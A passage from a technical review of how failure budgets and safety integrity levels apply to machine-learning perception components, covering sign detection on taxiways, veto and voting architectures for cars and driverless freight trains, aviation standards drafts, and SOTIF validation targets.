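The developers estimate m and σ from training examples. To be safe, they replace each estimate with a confidence limit on the unfavourable side, which means a higher average and a larger spread. Each true value has probability γ of lying beyond its limit. Since α depends on both estimates and either limit could be wrong, Braband and Schäbe use α + 2γ as the algorithm's probability of dangerous failure. This is cautious because it treats the classifier as always failing if either limit is wrong.

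At SIL 1, the PFD must not exceed 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's half equally between α and 2γ. They mention the SIL 4 limit of 0.0001 but leave the calculation to the reader. The same proportions give the following figures.

| Share of PFD | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Algorithm: misclassification, α | 0.025 | 0.000025 |
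| Algorithm: wrong estimates, 2γ | 2 × 0.0125 | 2 × 0.0000125 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

At SIL 1 the classifier may misclassify at most one in 40 left objects, and at SIL 4 only one in 40,000. Developers can meet the stricter limit by moving the boundary further from the left group. With 100 training examples from that group, the boundary would have to be about 2.6 estimated standard deviations above the group's average at SIL 1, and about 6.1 at SIL 4. Unless the right group is very far away, the SIL 4 boundary would put many right objects on the left. Those errors aren't dangerous here, but they make the machine stop unnecessarily, and it would be of little use if that happened most of the time.

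The SIL 4 figure also depends almost entirely on the assumption of a bell curve. A hundred examples may show that the middle of the distribution has roughly the right shape, but they contain almost no information about an event that happens once in 40,000 cases. If the true distribution has more extreme values than a bell curve, α could be many times too low, and γ would not cover the error, because it allows only for bad luck in estimating m and σ. Braband and Schäbe call the example "academic" because they assume they know the true model, and developers would have to justify that assumption in practice.

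Adding α and γ also combines two different risks. An α of 0.025 means about one dangerous object in 40 gets through. A γ of 0.0125 means a 1 in 80 chance that an estimate was too optimistic, in which case every copy of the product is worse than its developers believe. Braband and Schäbe acknowledge that treating γ as a probability of this kind requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which probability expresses a degree of belief. An operator with a single machine might accept the sum as a fair statement of the risk, but a railway that installs the same classifier on 500 trains would probably want to see the two numbers separately.

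### Why Braband and Schäbe look for a way out

The mathematics in Braband and Schäbe's calculation is already complicated, even though their classifier uses only one measurement with a known distribution. A camera image contains millions of values, and nobody knows how they are distributed. Braband and Schäbe expect the analysis to become harder as the model becomes more flexible, and they suggest restricting the types of model allowed in critical systems.

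Braband and Schäbe also doubt that a single measure of accuracy is enough. They cite four graphs by the statistician Francis Anscombe. The graphs' main statistics, including the fitted line, agree to at least two decimal places. The line fits well in one graph, but in another the points follow a curve, in a third one stray point tilts the line, and in the last a single distant point determines its slope. An assessor who saw only the statistics could not tell the graphs apart. They therefore want the assessor to examine the model itself and to check that the training data are representative.

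Misclassified training examples also need care, because a misclassified example may be an outlier or may mean that the model gets a whole region of similar inputs wrong. Braband and Schäbe want either no errors on the training data or a reliable calculation of the error probability, with each error weighted by its importance. They considered relying on a record of failure-free use instead, but the hours they cite, 3 million for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, are hard to accumulate.

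The paper recommends two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to use AI only where its mistakes can't cause serious harm, so that it needs no SIL. The second is to have a simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, check every dangerous decision and block it if necessary. Neither gives the trained model any of the failure budget, even though the paper earlier proposes a share for it.

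Braband and Schäbe set a challenge for anyone who wants to give the model a share of the failure budget. A developer has a set of points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and can collect a limited number of additional points. The rule that generated the points is unknown, and a safety function with a given SIL depends on classifying new points correctly. They ask what assumptions would let the developer make a safety argument that satisfies a standard such as IEC 61508, and how anyone could check those assumptions in practice. They argue that if nobody can answer this for two dimensions, at least some types of AI cannot be used for safety.

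The challenge is fair, but it is stricter than what standards require for hardware. Engineers estimate a valve's failure rate from the record of similar valves, without a full model of how corrosion spreads. A developer could do the same with the classifier by testing it on new points from the same source, whatever rule generated them. The developer would then have to check the assumption that future points will come from that source, which is still difficult. The method also requires many more test points as the SIL rises.

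### A formula borrowed from safety sensors

A standard for sensors offers a way to set the model's share when the SIL limits failures per hour instead of per demand. IEC TS 62998-1, published in 2019, covers sensors that protect people from machinery. A laser scanner that measures the distance to a worker never gives exactly the right distance, even in perfect working order, and its error depends on dust, light and the worker's clothing. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, see the same kind of variation in the outputs of trained models and propose to judge models by the same formula:

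P > 1 − L / D

P is the probability that an output is within the safe range, L is the highest dangerous failure frequency the SIL allows, and D is the number of demands per hour. The formula rearranges the earlier one for converting errors into dangerous failures per hour. Here the dangerous failure frequency is D × (1 − P), which must stay below L.

The sensor standard defines performance classes from A to F. SIL 3 corresponds to class E, in which P must exceed 1 − 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, so no more than one output in 40 million may be unsafe. Class A allows about one in 400. The SIL 3 ceiling is 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so the class E limit fits a function that has to act four times an hour.

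Morikawa and Matsubara apply the formula to a model that estimates the distance to an object and whose errors follow a bell curve. To meet class E, the safe range must extend about 5.6 standard deviations on either side of the true distance. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the machine must remain safe when the model is wrong by up to 56 cm. A designer could achieve this without improving the model, by making the machine stop 56 cm earlier. The method has this advantage because the safe range depends on the machine as well as on the model.

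The argument again depends mostly on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve. A bell curve may describe small errors in distance well, but a model can also confuse a person with the wall behind them and give an estimate that is wrong by metres. If this happened once in 10,000 images, it would have little effect on the standard deviation but would make unsafe outputs 4,000 times as common as class E allows.

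Morikawa works for the Japanese engineering company Witz and Matsubara at Nagoya University. They compare five approaches by cost and difficulty, and the formula and reliance on a record of past use tie for the best score. A separate safety monitor scores worse because it needs extra hardware. They note, however, that engineers lack experience with the formula and that the sensor standard is not widely used, and they want each industry to discuss whether the formula is suitable. They also believe that existing functional safety standards do not allow developers to design a component with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. Developers who used the formula would therefore still have to persuade an assessor that its result is admissible.

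### From an aircraft's safety objective to a miss rate

Pai's braking aid, which warns pilots of "no entry" signs on taxiways, is a more complete example because its calculation begins with a hazard and ends with requirements for the model and its test data. Pai adapted the example from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues.

The system has about 1.2 seconds to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second, and the system has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot takes to react and another 20 while braking, which leaves 19 metres for detection. The component bases its decision on 12 images.

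Pilots already watch for signs, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. The safety assessment therefore rates a missing or false warning as a minor condition, with an objective of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A flight lasts four hours on average, so the objective allows 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. The fault tree allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to signs that the component misses, and leaves the rest for other causes such as hardware failures and false warnings. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴, stated as a limit per taxi operation with one sign in view.

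The component needs 6 detections, in any order, to confirm a sign, so it misses the sign if it fails in 7 or more images. If p is the probability of a miss in a single image, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For example, there are 792 ways to choose the 7 images in which the component misses the sign, and each has a probability of p⁷ × (1 − p)⁵. With p = 0.1, the terms add up to 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the budget. With p = 0.124, they add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is the whole budget. Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing and keeps the difference as a margin.

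The permitted miss rate depends on how many detections the component needs to confirm a sign. The binomial formula gives these limits for a budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴:

| Detections needed | Sign missed if the component fails in | Highest miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 12 | 8 or more images | about 0.17 |
| 6 of 12 | 7 or more images | 0.124 |
| 7 of 12 | 6 or more images | about 0.08 |

Requiring fewer detections lets developers use a less accurate network, but it also makes the component more likely to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai leaves false detections for later work and acknowledges that leaving them out makes the requirements too optimistic.

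Dmitriev and colleagues required 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. They used the Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counting rare events, although they acknowledged that the binomial is more precise. Pai considers their justification for both choices weak. Under the binomial formula, a miss rate of 0.19 with 5 detections leads to a missed sign about 4 times in 10,000, which is twice the budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The two studies start from the same aircraft and hazard, but one allows almost twice as many misses per image as the other. The gap comes partly from the different number of detections and partly from the choice of distribution.

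Pai also corrects the original fault tree. Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missed sign as a loss of the warning function, as if the equipment had stopped working. But the component can miss a sign while every part of the system is running normally, so Pai classes the miss as a malfunction. The difference matters to anyone monitoring the aircraft's health, because a missed sign, unlike a dead camera, can't trigger a fault message.

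The binomial formula assumes that errors in successive images are independent, which Pai concedes is not true of video. Pai argues that the formula only sets the requirement. Developers still have to verify the finished component by testing it on real sequences of images, where the errors may be related, and showing that it misses no more than one sign in 5,000. This test is essential because a network could meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still fail the limit for whole signs.

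The aircraft example doesn't show that a 10% miss rate would be acceptable elsewhere. The objective is lenient because the pilots are the main safeguard. If the system braked automatically and nobody was watching for signs, a miss would have more serious consequences and the budget would be smaller. Pai leaves the automatic braking function out of the calculation.

### How many images the test needs

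A measured miss rate of 10% might be lower than the true rate by chance. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result on how far an average from a random sample can stray from the true value, to find how many test images are enough:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured rate and the true one, and δ is the probability of a larger difference. The true rate must stay below 0.124 and the measured rate below 0.1, which leaves a gap of 0.024. Pai allows half of that gap for sampling error, so ε = 0.012, and sets δ at 0.001. These values require 26,393 test images. With a test of that size, a network that misses 10% has a true miss rate of no more than 11.2%, except for a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sample is unrepresentative.

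The images have to be independent and representative of the airports where the aircraft will operate. Twelve frames of the same sign taken on the same afternoon would not count as twelve independent images. Collecting over 26,000 separate views of "no entry" signs would take considerable effort but would not be impossible.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution, which makes it pessimistic. Pai suggests that a normal approximation would need fewer images, and with the same ε and δ it needs roughly 7,000. Halving the tolerance ε to 0.006 would quadruple the number of images from 26,393 to more than 105,000. Pai's test is manageable because the permitted miss rate is high and the component combines 12 images. If the function had to work from a single image, the miss rate would have to be below 2 × 10⁻⁴, and by the same inequality a tolerance of half that size would require about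 380 million images.

Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose to use a bound on the error as well as the measured error itself. Their bound has the form

true error ≤ error on the training data + allowance

where the allowance depends on the training data, on the range of models the training could have produced, and on the required confidence. An engineer would enter the resulting figure in the hazard analysis. If it is too high, the developers add training data, including near misses, and train the model again. Kaindl and Kramer consider this more ambitious than the usual treatment of car software, for which ISO 26262 requires no probabilities.

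The error bounds available in 2020 were too loose to show that a network meets a failure budget. Kaindl and Kramer report that even an improved bound differed from the measured error by orders of magnitude, although it ranked models roughly correctly. Such a bound can help developers choose between two networks. Adding hand-picked near misses also causes a statistical problem, because the bounds assume that training and test data come from the same distribution. A test on fresh images, as in Pai's example, needs no allowance for the model's complexity.

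### The dispute among aviation committees

Pai helped bring this question to the two committees that are writing aviation's main standard for machine learning. G-34 belongs to SAE International, an American engineering association, and WG-114 belongs to EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment. They have worked together since 2019. Their joint document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, gives guidance on developing aircraft and air traffic systems that contain trained models.

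In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported that the committees were divided over whether a trained model has failure modes and failure rates. Pai called the topic "already controversial" and saw the same two camps as in the older argument over conventional software.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) agrees with those who want a number for machine learning failures. In its 2024 guidance, it asks applicants to list the ways a machine learning component can fail. If the safety assessment is quantitative, the component's measured performance should give a conservative estimate of each failure's probability. Pai thinks this contradicts EASA's position that software has no failure rate. EASA could reply that a trained model's errors are much more common and much easier to sample than those of certified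 software. That would be a practical reason to treat the two differently, but it would not remove the inconsistency.

EASA's example of the procedure resembles Pai's calculation. The applicant chooses a measure of performance, converts it to a failure probability and adds a margin for the difference between training and new data. The applicant then works out how later processing, such as combining several images, changes the probability. EASA also wants applicants to look for regions of the operating conditions where errors are concentrated, and to limit the system's use or change its design accordingly. This addresses the weakness of averages, since a detector that fails mostly in low sun would need a remedy for low sun even if its overall rate were acceptable.

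In a footnote, EASA admits that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging" and needs more investigation. Development assurance levels run from A, the strictest, to E, and EASA will at first reject machine learning components that contain anything at level A or B. This excludes, for now, functions whose failure could destroy an aircraft, which have failure-rate objectives as low as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

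SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, also gives level C as the maximum for airborne systems, and it restricts the first issue of the standard to models that stop learning before they enter service. On failure rates, the slides are closer to the software tradition. They state that "once deployed, an ML model is software" and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and they treat only failures of the supporting hardware as random. But they also describe the approach as performance-based and equate safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

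These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its requirements. Under Pai's requirements, a network that misses 9% of signs per image is correct and one that misses 13% is not. Developers then verify the 9% miss rate once, and the model passes or fails like any other software. Both camps could accept this, because it gives a pass-or-fail result while still allowing a set error rate.

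The two sides would still disagree about where the threshold comes from and what happens to the result. Pai derives the threshold by including missed signs in the fault tree, which the recommended practice for aircraft reserves for hardware failures. If the committees keep trained models out of the tree, developers will need another way to decide that 10% is acceptable and 13% is not. EASA goes further than Pai and feeds the measured performance back into the safety assessment, so a model that did better than required could free part of the budget for other components. A pass or fail verdict would not show how much better the model did.

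Even the committees' descriptions of the technology differ. *WG-114*, the web page of EUROCAE's working group, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software. Like Khlaaf's use of "non-deterministic", this description doesn't fit frozen models, the only kind that the committees' first issue covers.

The standard is behind schedule. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. At that time, the committees expected a second ballot in March 2026 and publication in June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and did not expect the supporting information and worked cases until June 2027. The title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the document a "Process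 Standard", while the current title uses the phrase "Development and Assurance considerations".

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to comments on its first proposed AI rules, published in November 2025. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a third issue of its guidance for comment. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. Pai's objective of 10⁻³ depends on a pilot who is also looking for the sign, so a system without that pilot would need a new safety assessment and probably a much lower miss rate.

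## The view that redundancy and conventional safeguards should carry the budget

Pai's sign detector is allowed to miss 10% of images because a pilot is also watching for the sign. Where nobody is watching, something else has to catch the model's misses. Many engineers doubt that any single model will reach a high SIL, and they want the architecture around it to meet the target instead. Braband and Schäbe, for example, proposed a conventional system that can block the AI's decisions.

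The architecture can catch the model's misses in three ways. A simple conventional channel can overrule the model, several channels can perform the same function while a voter compares their answers, or a monitor can warn that an answer may be wrong. All three leave some of the model's errors in the failure budget, but they let the model be far less reliable than the function as a whole.

### A simple channel that can veto the model

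A veto works like the shutdown function on the tank, with the model in place of the unreliable outlet valve. In the earlier braking example, a model that missed 1 obstacle in 100 caused 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, or about one a year in continuous use. Suppose the designers add an emergency brake that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. If this brake fails on 1 in 1,000 of the obstacles that the model misses, the rate falls to 10⁻⁷ per hour, the SIL 3 ceiling. The model's error rate still matters because it determines how often the brake has to act, so a model that missed ten times as many obstacles would raise the result to 10⁻⁶ per hour.

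The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers cannot verify with a simple one that they can, and it switches to the simple one when the system approaches an unsafe region. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, applied the idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. The model drives the car, while a separate safety layer groups lidar points into objects with a geometric algorithm that involves no learning. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

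y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be. For an obstacle of a given height, the formula gives the distance at which detection is certain, and the car's braking distance then gives a maximum speed at which it can always stop in time. If the model fails to react to an obstacle, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop.

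*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) compares this veto with the model alone and with a new design in which the safety layer also uses the model's lane detection. It gives formulas for the probability of a wrong driving command when the model's lane detection, obstacle detection or both are faulty. In these formulas, f₁ is the probability that a lane detection fault leads to a wrong command, f₂ is the same probability for an obstacle detection fault, and f₃ is the probability that a lane detection fault spreads to the safety layer.

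| Faulty function | Model alone | Veto | Veto with lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Lane detection | f₁ | f₁ | f₁ |
| Both | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | f₁ | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ |

For example, if f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.1, the bottom row is 0.6 for the model alone, 0.2 for the veto and 0.24 for the veto with lane information. The formulas do not give an hourly failure rate, because they assume a fault has already occurred.

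The zeros in the table also rest on the assumption that the safety layer never fails within its verified conditions. Those conditions are narrow, since every sensor must be working and obstacles must be stationary or moving away from the car. An engineer drawing up a failure budget would replace the zeros with the failure probabilities of the lidar, its processor and the brakes, plus the probability that the car meets an obstacle outside the verified conditions, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

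### Six channels on a driverless freight train

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates what voting can achieve on freight trains with no staff on board. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) describes the design in more detail. Driverless metros have run for decades, but on protected track, often with screen doors along the platforms. Freight trains use open lines, where they may meet a person, a fallen tree or a car stuck on a level crossing. The interlocking keeps other trains out of the way, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects.

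The design confines machine learning to perception. Conventional software works out where the train can stop and chooses a response. If an obstacle is far away, the train slows in case it clears, and stops if it does not. If the obstacle is too close for the ordinary brakes, the train uses its emergency brakes. Engineers can certify the conventional software under existing railway standards.

The obstacle detector consists of three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A module reports a clear track only if both of its channels do. A voter then compares the three modules, and the train keeps going only if all three report a clear track. A perception error therefore causes a collision only if all six channels miss the obstacle.

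Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. They found no published results below 2% for either kind of channel. They also assume that the detector faces an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, or 2/24 times per hour. Multiplying the miss probabilities gives the following results.

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
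| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules that must agree | 0.0016² = 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules that must agree | 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

(For a single module, Gleirscher and colleagues print 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which does not follow from their own inputs. The figure in the table is from Peleska and colleagues.)

The target is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the highest failure rate that SIL 3 allows. According to both papers, SIL 3 is strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. Trains carrying dangerous goods would still need a driver on board. The failure rate is twice the target with two modules and almost 300 times lower than the target with three, provided that the channels miss obstacles independently.

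The design is appealing because it replaces a target nobody could test directly with one that is easy to test. Developers can check a miss rate of 4% with several hundred obstacles, whereas a record of failure-free use would take millions of hours to build.

The 4% comes from reports of how often such methods misclassify images, but the calculation uses it as the probability of missing an obstacle entirely. Since a train sees each obstacle in many images, the assumption is cautious as long as the published results hold for real obstacles on real lines. Peleska and colleagues could not check this because there was no public dataset of railway obstacle images in 2023. They also limit the design to 120 km/h because they found no reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. They consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now.

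The calculation for the six channels also leaves out the voter that compares the modules. Peleska and colleagues require the voter to meet SIL 4, which allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, about 30 times the rate for the six channels together. The complete function could still meet its target, but adding a fourth module would lower its failure rate by almost nothing unless the designers also duplicated the voter.

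The railway standards do not yet allow this argument. EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway signalling electronics, gives credit for redundancy only against random hardware failures, and a neural network's misses are systematic. Peleska and colleagues therefore turn to UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and to the SOTIF standard for cars, both of which allow for errors that remain after imperfect training. UL 4600 contains no numerical targets for SILs, so the 10⁻⁷ target still has to come from the railway standards.

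### Warnings that turn a silent error into a declared one

A model's mistake does less harm if it comes with a warning, because the rest of the system can then slow the vehicle down, switch to a less capable but proven algorithm, or ask a driver to take over. Kläs and colleagues call a safety-related error without a warning a "DDC-caused safety violation", where DDC stands for "data-driven component". In their stop sign example, only misses without a warning count against the component's budget of 0.002.

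Their formula also covers use outside the conditions in which the developers tested the component:

P(violation) ≤ m · (1 − o − d) + o

Here m is an upper bound on the miss rate in testing, d is the proportion of misses that the monitor is shown to catch, and o is the probability that the component is operating outside the tested conditions. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails outside the tested conditions, because nobody can test such situations representatively. In their example, developers tested the component on German roads, and 1 use in 2,000 falls outside the tested conditions, for example because the car has crossed into France or the design of the signs has changed. They assume that the car has left Germany in half of these cases, which a satellite positioning check can reveal. The highest allowable miss rate in testing changes as follows.

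| What the calculation includes | Highest miss rate in testing |
|---|---|
| Misses within the tested conditions only | 0.20% |
| Also 1 use in 2,000 outside those conditions | 0.15% |
| Also a monitor that catches 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Also a position check that catches 99% of trips abroad | 0.25% |

The position check can be counted in the budget because fleet records show how often cars leave the country. More general detectors, which compare new images with those used in testing, are harder to count. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm on familiar images, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because they have no representative sample of those. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors without assigning them a number in the budget.

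Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor in the CARLA driving simulator. The monitor checks a rule that engineers write in advance. The rule requires the pedestrian detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor detected 29 of these violations. In one run, low sun made the detector lose a nearby pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor responded because a pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 3.6%.

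The detection rate of 94% is less impressive than it looks. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if the detector broke the rule that the monitor was built to check. In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. It would be similarly hard to tell from the detector's outputs that it had missed a pedestrian entirely. Even if the 31 failures were a fair sample of those on real roads, they would support a detection rate of only about 81% at 95% confidence, so a budget could not credit the monitor with 94%.

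### Dividing a requirement under ISO 26262

Carmakers have a formal procedure for sharing a safety requirement between redundant elements, called ASIL decomposition. ISO 26262 allows it if each element can fulfil the requirement without the other and the developers show that the two are sufficiently independent. They may then develop one or both elements to a lower grade than the original requirement. An ASIL D requirement can become:

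- one requirement at ASIL C and one at ASIL A
- two requirements at ASIL B
- one requirement at ASIL D and one under ordinary quality management

A trained model fits most easily into the last arrangement. The lidar brake, for example, would have to meet ASIL D in full, and the model would need only ordinary quality management. If the requirement were instead split into two at ASIL B, the developers would have to show that they had built the model to ASIL B, which raises again the question of what rigorous development means for something that learns its behaviour from data.

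The procedure resembles the freight train's voting but involves no multiplication. It reduces the required rigour of development but leaves the numerical target for random hardware failures unchanged, and it gives no figure for how often either element may miss a pedestrian. Requiring each element to fulfil the requirement alone is also demanding. For example, a safety layer that guarantees detection only of stationary obstacles does not fulfil a requirement to avoid hitting pedestrians, so it could not take on ASIL D for that requirement.

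### The cost of false alarms

Each additional channel that can stop a vehicle makes a dangerous miss less likely and a needless stop more likely. Any of the freight train's six channels can stop the train by itself. If each channel falsely reported an obstacle once every 100 hours, at different times, the train would stop needlessly about every 17 hours. Each stop delays the train and may block the line for other trains.

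Peleska and colleagues suggest that the train could eventually follow the majority of the three modules, so that a false alarm in one of them would no longer stop it. A dangerous failure would then occur if only two modules missed the same obstacle. With channels that miss 4%, this would happen 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, more than six times the permitted rate. To meet the target, each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5%, which is close to the best results that Gleirscher and colleagues found.

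Bansal and colleagues measured the cost of a veto in CARLA. They made the model ignore obstacles by replaying driving commands that they had recorded on an empty road, and they ran each design ten times. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, the model alone crashed every time, and both veto designs stopped the car every time. With an obstacle in the next lane, nothing hit it, but the designs differed in how often the car reached the end of the route:

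| Design | Routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 seconds |
| Veto | 1 of 10 | 15.3 seconds |
| Veto with lane information | 7 of 10 | 15.1 seconds |

The plain veto has no lane information, so it brakes hard for any nearby obstacle. With lane information, the safety layer brakes only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the throttle for those in the next lane. The tests used stationary obstacles, clear weather and no other traffic, and ten runs are too few for precise rates. Even so, the gap between one completed route and seven is large enough to show why a manufacturer might hesitate to fit the plain veto.

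The safety layer can also help the car avoid an obstacle without stopping. In a separate test with 39 runs, it sent the obstacle's position to the car's route planner instead of braking at once. The car got past the obstacle and finished in 29 runs, all of which relied on the planner starting to change lanes early enough. In the other runs, the safety layer still had to stop the car.

### Functions without a safe state

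A voter that stops the train whenever its channels disagree does not need to determine which channel is right, because a stopped train is safe and can wait until someone takes over by remote control or a driver comes on board. Peleska and colleagues handle fog and sandstorms the same way. If the cameras deliver useless images, the system reports a failure and the train makes an emergency stop.

An aircraft in flight has no comparable safe state, since it has to keep flying until it lands. Pai's braking aid is an exception among aircraft functions because it works on the ground. If two channels disagree about what is ahead, designers can tell that one of them is wrong but not which one. They therefore need at least three channels and a majority vote, and they have to accept a higher rate of dangerous failures. In the freight train's figures, moving from unanimous to majority voting multiplies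 that rate by almost 2,000.

Yang and Wang describe the alternative as a "fail-operational" response, in which the system switches to a redundant component when the monitor detects a violation. They prefer a simple backup without AI. For an aircraft, that backup would have to be able to complete the flight, so an emergency brake would not be enough.

### Tasks that only the model can perform

The lidar brake works because finding a solid object ahead requires only geometry. On a taxiway, lidar can show that a "no entry" sign is there but not what it means. A channel that checks the sign detector therefore has to recognise signs too, and it will probably make its own mistakes. Gleirscher and colleagues already assume this in the freight train design, where they give the conventional image processing the same 4% miss rate as the neural network, so it serves as a second imperfect detector rather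 than a verified check on the first.

The new Simplex design has the same difficulty with lane information. Traditional safety designs keep unverified model outputs out of the safety layer, but this layer needs the model's lane estimates to tell which obstacles matter. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe, because it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that every Simplex design assumes that some other parts, such as the brakes, work. That is reasonable, but a wrong lane estimate can now also make the safety layer ignore an obstacle straight ahead. The failure budget therefore has to include an error rate for the model's lane detection. In the CARLA tests, the same network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections.

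Kläs and colleagues observe that a safety architecture can make a trained component less critical but can seldom remove it from the safety-critical path. For one task on the freight train, even an error rate cannot be established. A driver who notices unusual noises or signs of overheating judges from experience whether the train is fit to continue. Peleska and colleagues' design included a module to replace this judgement, but they dropped it from their assessment because it was unclear how to specify adequate performance or how to evaluate it.

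## The view that the whole system should be judged by its harm rate

The freight train calculation needed a miss rate for every channel. Parts of the car industry instead start with the harm rate of the whole system. On this view, if driverless cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets, it should not matter how often the detector misses a pedestrian in an image, or how engineers would divide a failure budget among the cameras, the model and the brakes.

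A harm rate is the number of injuries, deaths or harmful crashes per mile or per hour of use. It includes harm from events that a fault tree can easily leave out, such as two channels failing together. But developers can measure it only on the complete system, and someone has to decide what rate is acceptable.

### How SOTIF turns a harm rate into a test

The SOTIF standard, ISO 21448, sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) describes the SOTIF process as moving hazards from "unknown unsafe" to "known unsafe" by finding them, and then to "known safe" by reducing the risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ice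 sheets falling off the roof of a truck. This hazard is unknown until someone thinks of it or meets it on a test drive. Developers can then make the car keep a greater distance from trucks in winter.

Developers can't list the scenarios they don't know about, so they have to show that the remaining harm is rare enough. They set an acceptance criterion, which is the most harm they will tolerate. They then use it to derive a validation target, which is a test result that would show the car meets the criterion.

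The standard gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that activates when nothing is there, so the car behind may hit the braking car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps, and the illustrative figures below can be applied to them.

Suppose human drivers cause one rear-end collision with injuries per 10 million km. With a safety factor of 2, the acceptance criterion for the brake is one such collision per 20 million km. Most needless braking hurts nobody, however. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to stop in time in 10% of those, and half of the resulting collisions injure someone. Then

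acceptable rate of needless braking = (1 per 20 million km) / (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 1 per 200,000 km

To show this with 95% confidence, the test cars have to drive about three times as far, or 600,000 km, without braking needlessly even once. Demonstrating the injury rate directly would take 60 million km. If a car brakes needlessly after 500,000 km, the test has failed. The developers can't extend it and have to start a new one, usually after changing the system.

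Putze and colleagues find three faults in the standard's version of this calculation. It leaves out some of the conditions on which the probabilities depend. It covers only one dangerous behaviour, although several can lead to the same injury and their rates then have to be added. In the ice example, the car may follow the truck too closely or swerve badly when the ice falls. The standard also treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the car. For example, a car whose system works only in traffic jams will nearly always have another car close behind when the system is in use.

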